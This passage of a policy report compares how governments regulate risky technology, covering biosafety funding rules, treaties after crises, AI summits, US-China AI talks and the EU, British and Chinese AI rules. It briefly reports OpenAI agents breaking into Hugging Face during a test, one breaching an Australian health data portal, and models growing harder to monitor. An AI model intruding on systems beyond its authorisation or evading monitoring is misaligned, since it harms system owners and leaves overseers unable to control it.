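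### Better, stricter or only different?

| | 2017 framework | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens | Listed agents, plus work that could create a pandemic threat | Any biological agent, if one of seven outcomes could seriously harm society |
| Most dangerous work | Fundable after review | Fundable after review | Not fundable |
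| Main reviewer above the university | Health department committee | Funding agency or department | One body for all agencies, which advises the funder |
| Use by late November 2026 | Three projects examined by January 2023 | Withdrawn at the NIH before use | Awaiting instructions |

The 2026 policy is clearly stricter, and in a few respects it is better designed. A single body should treat similar projects more consistently than separate agencies would, and it must name its members and report every year, which answers some of the complaints about secrecy. Audits give researchers a reason to take their declarations seriously. Because the policy drops the list of agents, it covers a newly discovered virus from the start, without officials first having to add it. The policy also requires a review at least every four years, a safeguard the 1976 DNA guidelines lacked.

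The rules for the hardest task, separating dangerous experiments from useful ones, have mostly changed rather than improved. "Reasonably anticipated" was undefined in 2017, and "substantial risk" has no clear threshold now. Severe penalties make that vagueness more harmful, because a careful scientist will avoid harmless work that an auditor might misread, while a less careful one can still answer "no" and hope nobody challenges it. The government also discarded the 2024 policy before anyone could find out whether it worked, so officials had no experience of its use to draw on when they wrote the replacement.

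The United States can now withhold federal money from dangerous experiments more firmly than it could in 2011. It still has little legal power over work it doesn't fund, and the expert body that would examine doubtful cases was still unproven in late 2026.

### Private and foreign laboratories

No general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service, and privately funded work mostly escapes federal policy unless it involves a listed agent. The 2026 policy narrows the gap slightly. Institutions with federal life-science grants must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the policy does not forbid it. The policy only encourages companies and institutes without federal money to adopt similar checks, and warns that ignoring them may affect their chances of federal funding later. According to the policy, only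 legislation could stop all such research by American organisations. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent reviewer, but they concern federally funded projects.

The ban also does not cover research done entirely on a computer, unless it involves a country or person of concern. If a scientist uses AI to design a more dangerous virus, the policy applies only when the proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government's response for now is a group of officials who will monitor the combination of AI and biology.

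The policy can end American funding for a foreign experiment, but it cannot prevent the work from going ahead. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, and under the new rules a Dutch or European funder could still pay for a similar study. When the United States withdraws its money, it also loses the ability to attach conditions to the research. The NIH made 38% fewer grants a year to projects with foreign components in 2025 and 2026 than in the three years before, according to the Economist's analysis of internal data, though the fall reflects wider cuts as well as this policy. The conditions on NIH grants had limited value in Wuhan, where the institute refused to cooperate after the pandemic and investigators could not retrieve records of research that the NIH had paid for.

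The number of places that can do dangerous work has grown. In a *New York Times* essay quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, the molecular biologist Alina Chan counts at least 53 laboratories at the highest safety level in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999. She wants a binding standard enforced by a regulator independent of both the scientists and their funders. The American review body falls short of that because the funding agencies set it up and can reject its advice. Even a fully independent American regulator would have no authority over laboratories in most of the 22 countries.

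## Do international agreements mature with time or follow crises?

A treaty can cover laboratories and companies that no single country controls, but negotiating one usually takes years. Lawyers at the United Nations began work in 1949 on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties themselves. Governments adopted it in 1969, and it took effect in 1980. The Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years just to negotiate. But governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines after 14 months of talks in 1996 and 1997, and they adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster.

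### Five conditions for a treaty after a shock

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19 to find out when a "warning shot" leads to an international agreement. A warning shot, in this sense, is any event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to officials and the public, whether or not it does serious harm. Agreements seemed more likely when five conditions were met:

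1. an institution already existed with technical experts and enough trust to bring rival countries together;
2. the cause of the harm was clear;
3. the harm crossed borders;
4. the main countries' political interests were aligned;
5. a technical or legal solution was ready to use.

Four cases are too few to test five conditions, and the newsletter presents its list as a rough map, not a predictive model. The history of the agreements supports most of the list, although some of the agreements depended on earlier work that the newsletter leaves out.

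### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Fallout spread across Europe, and Soviet officials did not give a full account until late August. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first requires a country to warn others about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The second sets out how countries request and provide help.

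The Option Space attributes this speed mainly to the IAEA. The agency employed both nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member. A new forum would have had to win the trust of both sides in the Cold War before anyone could start drafting.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had done much of the drafting before the Chernobyl disaster. It published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on sharing information about cross-border radioactive releases in 1985. Government experts turned these into two conventions in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. This is strong evidence that earlier preparation helped governments respond to the crisis. The Three Mile Island accident, which harmed nobody abroad, had prompted some of the earlier work but did not lead to a treaty.

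The two conventions required fairly little of governments, and neither obliged any country to redesign or close a reactor. Binding duties on reactor safety came in the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, which relies on countries reviewing each other's reports instead of on penalties. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, which had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan. A shock may therefore speed up agreement on warnings and assistance much more than agreement on limits.

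### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for the next ten years. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

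The UN Environment Programme had spent years organising talks on ozone before British scientists reported the hole. In March 1985, two months before their report, governments adopted a convention on protecting the ozone layer. It committed them to share research but not to cut CFCs. By 1987 the chemical company DuPont supported international limits because it expected to profit from substitutes, and Secretary of State George Shultz had helped persuade a generally anti-regulatory American government to support a strong treaty.

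The ozone case fits one of the five conditions poorly. When governments signed the Protocol, scientists strongly suspected that CFCs had caused the hole but had not yet proved it. Scientists announced the decisive measurements, taken on research flights over Antarctica, about two weeks later. Governments had enough other evidence about CFCs to act without certainty about the hole.

Governments strengthened the Protocol over time. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join, and every country eventually did. According to The Option Space, the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

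The Montreal Protocol is the best example in favor of signing a weak agreement early, provided that the agreement includes a procedure for tightening it. But it was signed 13 years after the first warning, and the world could wait that long because ozone loss was gradual and mostly reversible.

### Pandemics

In 1995 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks. Work went slowly until SARS spread across several continents in 2003, and members adopted the revision two years later. The Option Space correctly treats this as a change within an existing framework rather than a new treaty, but the Regulations are legally binding on nearly every country, so eight years of slow preparation followed by an outbreak did produce binding law. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to more calls for coordination but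 no new binding agreement.

COVID-19 was far worse, with more than 7 million recorded deaths and estimates of excess deaths ranging from 19 million to 36 million, according to a Chatham House study of earlier crises. WHO members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared an emergency. The United States stayed out. The agreement gives WHO no direct power to enforce it, and it left one of the hardest questions, how countries will share virus samples and the vaccines developed from them, to a later annex. Countries could not sign the agreement until members adopted that annex, so the agreement was not binding on any country when members adopted it in 2025.

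The most severe crisis does not always produce the strongest agreement. COVID-19 did not, even though WHO already existed and the harm crossed every border. Governments competed for vaccines and disagreed about where the virus came from, which gave them a reason to blame each other. After Chernobyl, by contrast, investigators traced the radiation to one reactor.

### The financial crisis and a computer worm

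Chatham House compared the pandemic with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and with WannaCry, malicious software used to lock computers and demand payment. The financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, and officials understood how it was spreading. They could work through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. They agreed on Basel III, a set of stricter capital requirements for banks, and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. International standards can have real effect without a treaty. Basel III binds banks because governments wrote it into their own laws.

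WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but the attack led to very little international governance, because no international body had the authority or a prepared procedure to respond.

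Chatham House concludes that crises usually speed up existing procedures and rarely create new ones. It also argues that progress on binding AI governance has stalled and will probably need a significant disruption to restart. The three cases support the first conclusion better than the second. Governments have also reached agreements without a crisis, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which they adopted before armies were regularly using them.

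### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The blinding-laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty. These weapons can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Campaigners quoted by LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, say countries have been discussing rules for 13 years. In 2019, countries endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles.

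The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections about procedure also forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings.

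Delegates reached a compromise on autonomous weapons after 4 a.m. on 21 November. A group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

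The new mandate is stronger than the old one because the experts now have to write an instrument as well as discuss issues. They can do so because they had already agreed on elements it might contain. But militaries have been building autonomous functions into weapons while the talks continued, and such weapons have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The general laws of war still apply to these weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. As Collingridge's account of entrenchment suggests, a country that relies on autonomous weapons in a war has more reason to resist a ban than it did in 2013.

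Two of the five conditions were largely in place, because an institution existed and experts had drafted possible rules. The main one missing was political alignment. No single attack has shocked all the major military powers either, so this case cannot show whether a shock would have been enough.

Some observers and former military officials have suggested that supporters could leave the consensus forum, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. Canada and its partners did this with landmines after talks under the same 1980 convention produced only partial limits. They got a treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

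| Subject | Early warning or proposal | Shock | Agreement adopted | Warning to agreement | Shock to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | March 1979: Three Mile Island | April 1986: Chernobyl | September 1986: two conventions | 7½ years | 5 months |
| Ozone layer | June 1974: Molina and Rowland | May 1985: report of the ozone hole | September 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 years | 2 years 4 months |
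| Outbreak reporting | May 1995: request for a revision | March 2003: global alert over SARS | May 2005: revised Regulations | 10 years | 2 years 2 months |
| Pandemic preparedness | March 2003: global alert over SARS | January 2020: COVID-19 emergency | May 2025: Pandemic Agreement | 22 years | 5 years 4 months |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013: start of talks | No clear shock | None by late November 2026 | 13 years so far | – |

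Among these international cases, only the nuclear conventions followed their shock as quickly as the American safety laws usually did. Countries also normally have to ratify a treaty after its adoption before it binds them. The Montreal Protocol took effect 15 months after adoption, and the revised health regulations took effect after two years.

### The AI summits

After ChatGPT's release drew governments' attention to AI, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more followed in just over two years, a much faster start than most treaty talks get, but none of the four summits produced a binding commitment.

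| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What they agreed | Compared with the previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Frontier AI poses particular safety risks, and governments should study them together | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Closer cooperation on safety research, plus separate promises from 16 companies | More specific, with fewer countries |
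| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | General principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | Weaker on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary initiatives on access, skills and trustworthy AI | More countries, but no stricter |

The companies' promises in Seoul were the most demanding of these commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company set its own level and judged its own compliance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They add that most risk-management measures are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions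 have begun to require some of them by law.

The AI summits therefore didn't follow the ozone pattern. Governments adopted numerical limits at Montreal and later tightened them, whereas each AI summit had a new host, theme and text, and nobody had to reconcile that text with the last one. The first summit had "safety" in its title, the third had "action" and the fourth had "impact".

The scientific work lasted better. The Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which had reached its second edition by February 2026. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated experts to advise on that edition. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

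In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes so that their testers could compare methods and run joint exercises. China is not a member. In December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the network's name and described its work as measurement and evaluation. Practical cooperation continued, but the network cannot require companies to submit models or members to share results.

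### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only civilian uses. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and the dialogue lets almost every country discuss AI but cannot make rules. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

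These bodies fill part of the gap that The Option Space identifies, which is that AI has no organisation with the IAEA's combination of technical knowledge and diplomatic standing. They have no inspectors, laboratories or treaty-drafting team. If an AI disaster happened next year, governments would have a panel to explain the evidence but no equivalent of the texts the IAEA had published before Chernobyl.

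The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further and adopted a binding treaty on AI. It set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible, and finished in May 2024 with a convention that requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024. No disaster prompted this work, so it fits the idea that agreements mature with time better than anything else in AI diplomacy.

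The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories have done so. It exempts national security, and governments can choose how far to apply its detailed duties to private companies that are not working for the state. It has no rules on testing frontier models or warning other countries about an incident. The negotiators finished within five years partly because they avoided the questions on which governments disagree most.

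### The United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two sides held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

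At a summit in Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round in November. China's foreign ministry and the White House described the outcome similarly, though the White House called the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who wondered whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

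The nuclear convention of 1986, for example, specifies which accidents a country must report and what information it must send, and it requires every member to name an office that sends and receives warnings. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the United States and China would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is one likely trigger for a notification. OpenAI's agents have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later reported that one had breached a government health data portal.

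Chinese commentators have similar priorities. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States should define a "major risk" and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report one. It argues that a verbal promise is not enough.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These standards differ, since most military decisions do not concern major actions. No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military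 SI*). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The 2026 understanding covers far more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but its form is weaker, because the White House had put the 2024 understanding in writing. Trump's position is also unclear. He said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

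The timing suggests that events helped. Both governments were worried about AI-assisted hacking before the May summit, partly because the American company Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release over that risk. OpenAI's incidents came before the September agreement. But the leaders met mainly to stabilise trade, and the AI talks are part of the same process. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also end the AI dialogue.

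Starting with a narrow deal between two rivals has an encouraging precedent. Eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. A partial ban on nuclear tests followed two months later, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. But the two countries had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and the crisis had frightened both leaders.

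By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not published a definition of an AI incident, a deadline for reporting one, or a penalty for failing to report one. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials had scheduled the second round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

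## What did the European Union, Britain and China put in place from 2023 to 2026?

Governments don't need a treaty to regulate AI companies that sell to their own citizens. The EU started writing its AI law before ChatGPT existed, and by August 2026 it could fine the developers of frontier models. Britain promised a law on the same models in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. China issued binding rules within months of proposing them, though these mostly cover what chatbots say and how they treat users.

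### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI by its intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and labelled others "high-risk", including software that screens job applicants or helps run power grids. "High-risk" in the Act describes what people use a system for, not whether it could cause a catastrophe. A general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything, did not fit these categories.

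Some officials had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. National governments spent much of 2022 negotiating a section on general-purpose AI that left most of the detail to later rules. They adopted it as part of their joint position six days after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed direct duties on developers. France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation that November, but the final deal in December kept binding duties, in two tiers.

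Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

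ChatGPT made these duties a central part of the law, but legislators could agree on them within about a year because they already had a bill before them. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a law that the Commission first proposed in February 2023 would have entered into force in May 2026, and the duties on developers would have taken effect later.

### How the code of practice made the duties specific

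The Act sets out the duties of developers of the most capable models in broad terms. For example, they must report a serious incident "without undue delay", which could mean a day or a month. The Act therefore called for a code of practice to explain how to comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They missed a May 2025 deadline, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

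| Duty in the Act | What the code asks a developer to do |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Examine four named risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable |
| Evaluate the model | Send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time of release, and normally bring in outside evaluators |
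| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five days after a serious security breach and ten days after a death |
| Protect the model | Secure it against criminals and disloyal staff |

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show compliance with the Act another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while X accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

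The code deals with catastrophic risk more directly than any other rules the EU, Britain or China had in force by late 2026. It listed loss of control as a risk a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as it did under the Seoul promises, and can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its safety report. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

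### How long the Act has taken to apply

The amendments known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Lawmakers had signed them only on 8 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table shows the new timetable.

| Part of the AI Act | Date | Time since the April 2021 proposal |
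|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties on high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

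FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists an even later deadline, December 2030, for AI in certain large EU databases, almost ten years after the Act was proposed.

CMS says the EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards, guidance and the creation of national enforcement authorities all ran late. The EU did not formally cite its first standard under the Act until 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). That was ten weeks after the original compliance deadline, and the standard covers only quality management. In this case, officials had five years from the proposal and still did not finish the preparation on time.

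The postponement did not affect the duties on frontier models. National Law Review warns against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. But the postponement indirectly weakens protection against catastrophe, because the delayed rules cover AI used in critical infrastructure. A power company now has another 16 months to meet the Act's requirements for AI that helps run the grid.

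The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that the Act may be premature and will be difficult to amend. The Omnibus is partial evidence against the second point, because it became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Legislators also used it to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, after such images made with X's Grok tool caused a scandal in January 2026. The EU can therefore amend the Act quickly when there is a scandal or a deadline is close. It is less clear whether it could tighten the rules on frontier models as quickly over the companies' opposition.

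### What enforcement looked like by December 2026

From 2 August 2026 the AI Office could demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. It could also restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers had been under a legal duty for the previous year, but nobody could enforce it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the last month before these powers took effect, and a European association of small technology companies complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

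The AI Office sent its first formal questions within four weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

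According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and later seek restrictions or fines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission has reason to hesitate, because when it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and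 threatened to retaliate.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's new Labour government said in July 2024 that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Officials expected to have a draft by the end of that year. Twenty months after the promise, there was no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The government's next legislative programme, in May 2026, also left out an AI bill, although Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* reports that it included plans to let companies test AI products under relaxed rules.

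The government did not introduce a bill after Andy Burnham became prime minister either. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes a bill from a backbench MP, Alex Sobel, that would ban artificial superintelligence, but such bills rarely become law without government support. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

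Four days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he recalled that Britain's early laws protecting child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. Britain now has the opposite problem, because its AI Security Institute has expert testers but there is no frontier AI law to enforce.

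On 19 October the British government proposed adding a clause to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services. According to Miller in *Cyber security*, the clause would let ministers gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He adds that many people see the Hugging Face attack as the reason for the clause, and that companies would still not have to report near misses.

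Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She says ministers could inspect and test foreign developers' models if an essential service relied on them, with penalties for refusing. She objects that Parliament had little time to examine such wide powers. Much will depend on the detailed regulations. The government planned to write them after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

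Smith also worries that regulation will delay access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures are some evidence for her concern, but a frontier AI law cannot have caused the delays in Britain, which has no such law.

Ministers resisted an amendment that would have let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. They replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). That is true of models that anyone can download, but much less true of models that a company runs on its own servers.

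In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps. Three of these correspond closely to the tests of readiness: the government has no legal right to examine models before release, no general system of compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a deployment. The institute's access depends on companies' cooperation. Britain can study catastrophic risk in some depth, but it has to ask developers to act on what it finds.

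### China's short cycles

China had also begun before ChatGPT. It approved rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released the chatbot. Three more sets of rules followed:

- **Generative AI services:** the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, and the rules took effect that August, four months later.
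- **Labels on AI-generated content:** these took just under a year, from September 2024 to September 2025.
- **Human-like AI companions:** the regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months later. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents because of them, the South China Morning Post reported.

The comparison with the EU makes China look slightly better than it should, because Chinese regulators issued these rules without a vote in the legislature, whereas the AI Act had to pass the European Parliament and win the support of enough national governments. China's cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Short rulemaking cycles do have an advantage, though, because they let officials replace outdated rules quickly.

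Chinese regulators also check some services before the public can use them. A company offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register. Under technical guidance issued in February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks in the guidance concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights.

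These checks are only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. A model could pass them and still be able to break into a well-defended network. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not cover an accident with an internal system. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the risk of AI helping people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. Regulators can already suspend a public chatbot that breaks the rules, so they might be able to act quickly in an emergency if they recognised the danger.

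### Readiness or law on paper?

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on frontier developers | Yes, since August 2025 | None specific to frontier AI | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| Approach to catastrophic risk | Developers must assess and reduce it | Government testing with companies' consent | Mostly voluntary guidance |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, unused by early December 2026 | No general power | Yes, for public services that break the rules |

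The best argument that the extra years produced readiness is the EU's response to the Hugging Face attack. The EU already had duties, definitions and a date for enforcement, so it could formally question developers within about six weeks. Britain had no such law and took three months to propose a clause, which still needed detailed regulations. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, as saying that "Europe anticipated this development". On loss of control, the code of practice supports her claim.

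The opposing case is that the EU has mostly collected documents. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers say the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check them. If a developer understates a danger in its safety report, the law helps only if someone at the AI Office can tell. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists in mid-2024, few of them from industry. The specialists broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on technical detail.

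The EU is somewhat better prepared than it was in 2023. It now meets the test of having rules in force, which it failed then, and it can legally restrict a dangerous model, though probably not on the same day. Britain had the same three years, a respected testing institute and a public promise to legislate, but its legal power over frontier developers barely changed. The difference was mainly that the EU already had a bill under way when ChatGPT appeared and wrote into the law the dates when duties and powers would begin. Its officials therefore did not need a new political decision to start enforcing the law in August 2026.

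## What did the United States put in place from 2023 to 2026?

When ChatGPT appeared, Congress had no bill in progress comparable to the EU's AI Act. American rules on frontier AI have come from presidents, who can issue or cancel an order in a day, and from state legislatures. As of early December 2026, no federal statute required frontier developers to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident. A California law required both, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027.

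The table covers only rules aimed at catastrophic risk or at who can build frontier models. Consumer-protection law and other general statutes applied throughout.

| End of year | Federal rules in force | State laws in force | Adopted but not yet applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Limits on selling advanced chips to China | None | – |
| 2023 | Tighter chip limits | None | Duty on developers to report to the Commerce Department, under an executive order |
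| 2024 | Chip limits, tightened again, and the reporting duty | None | – |
| 2025 | Chip limits, partly loosened | None | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
| 2026 (early December) | Chip limits, with sales of some advanced chips allowed under licence | SB 53 | RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |

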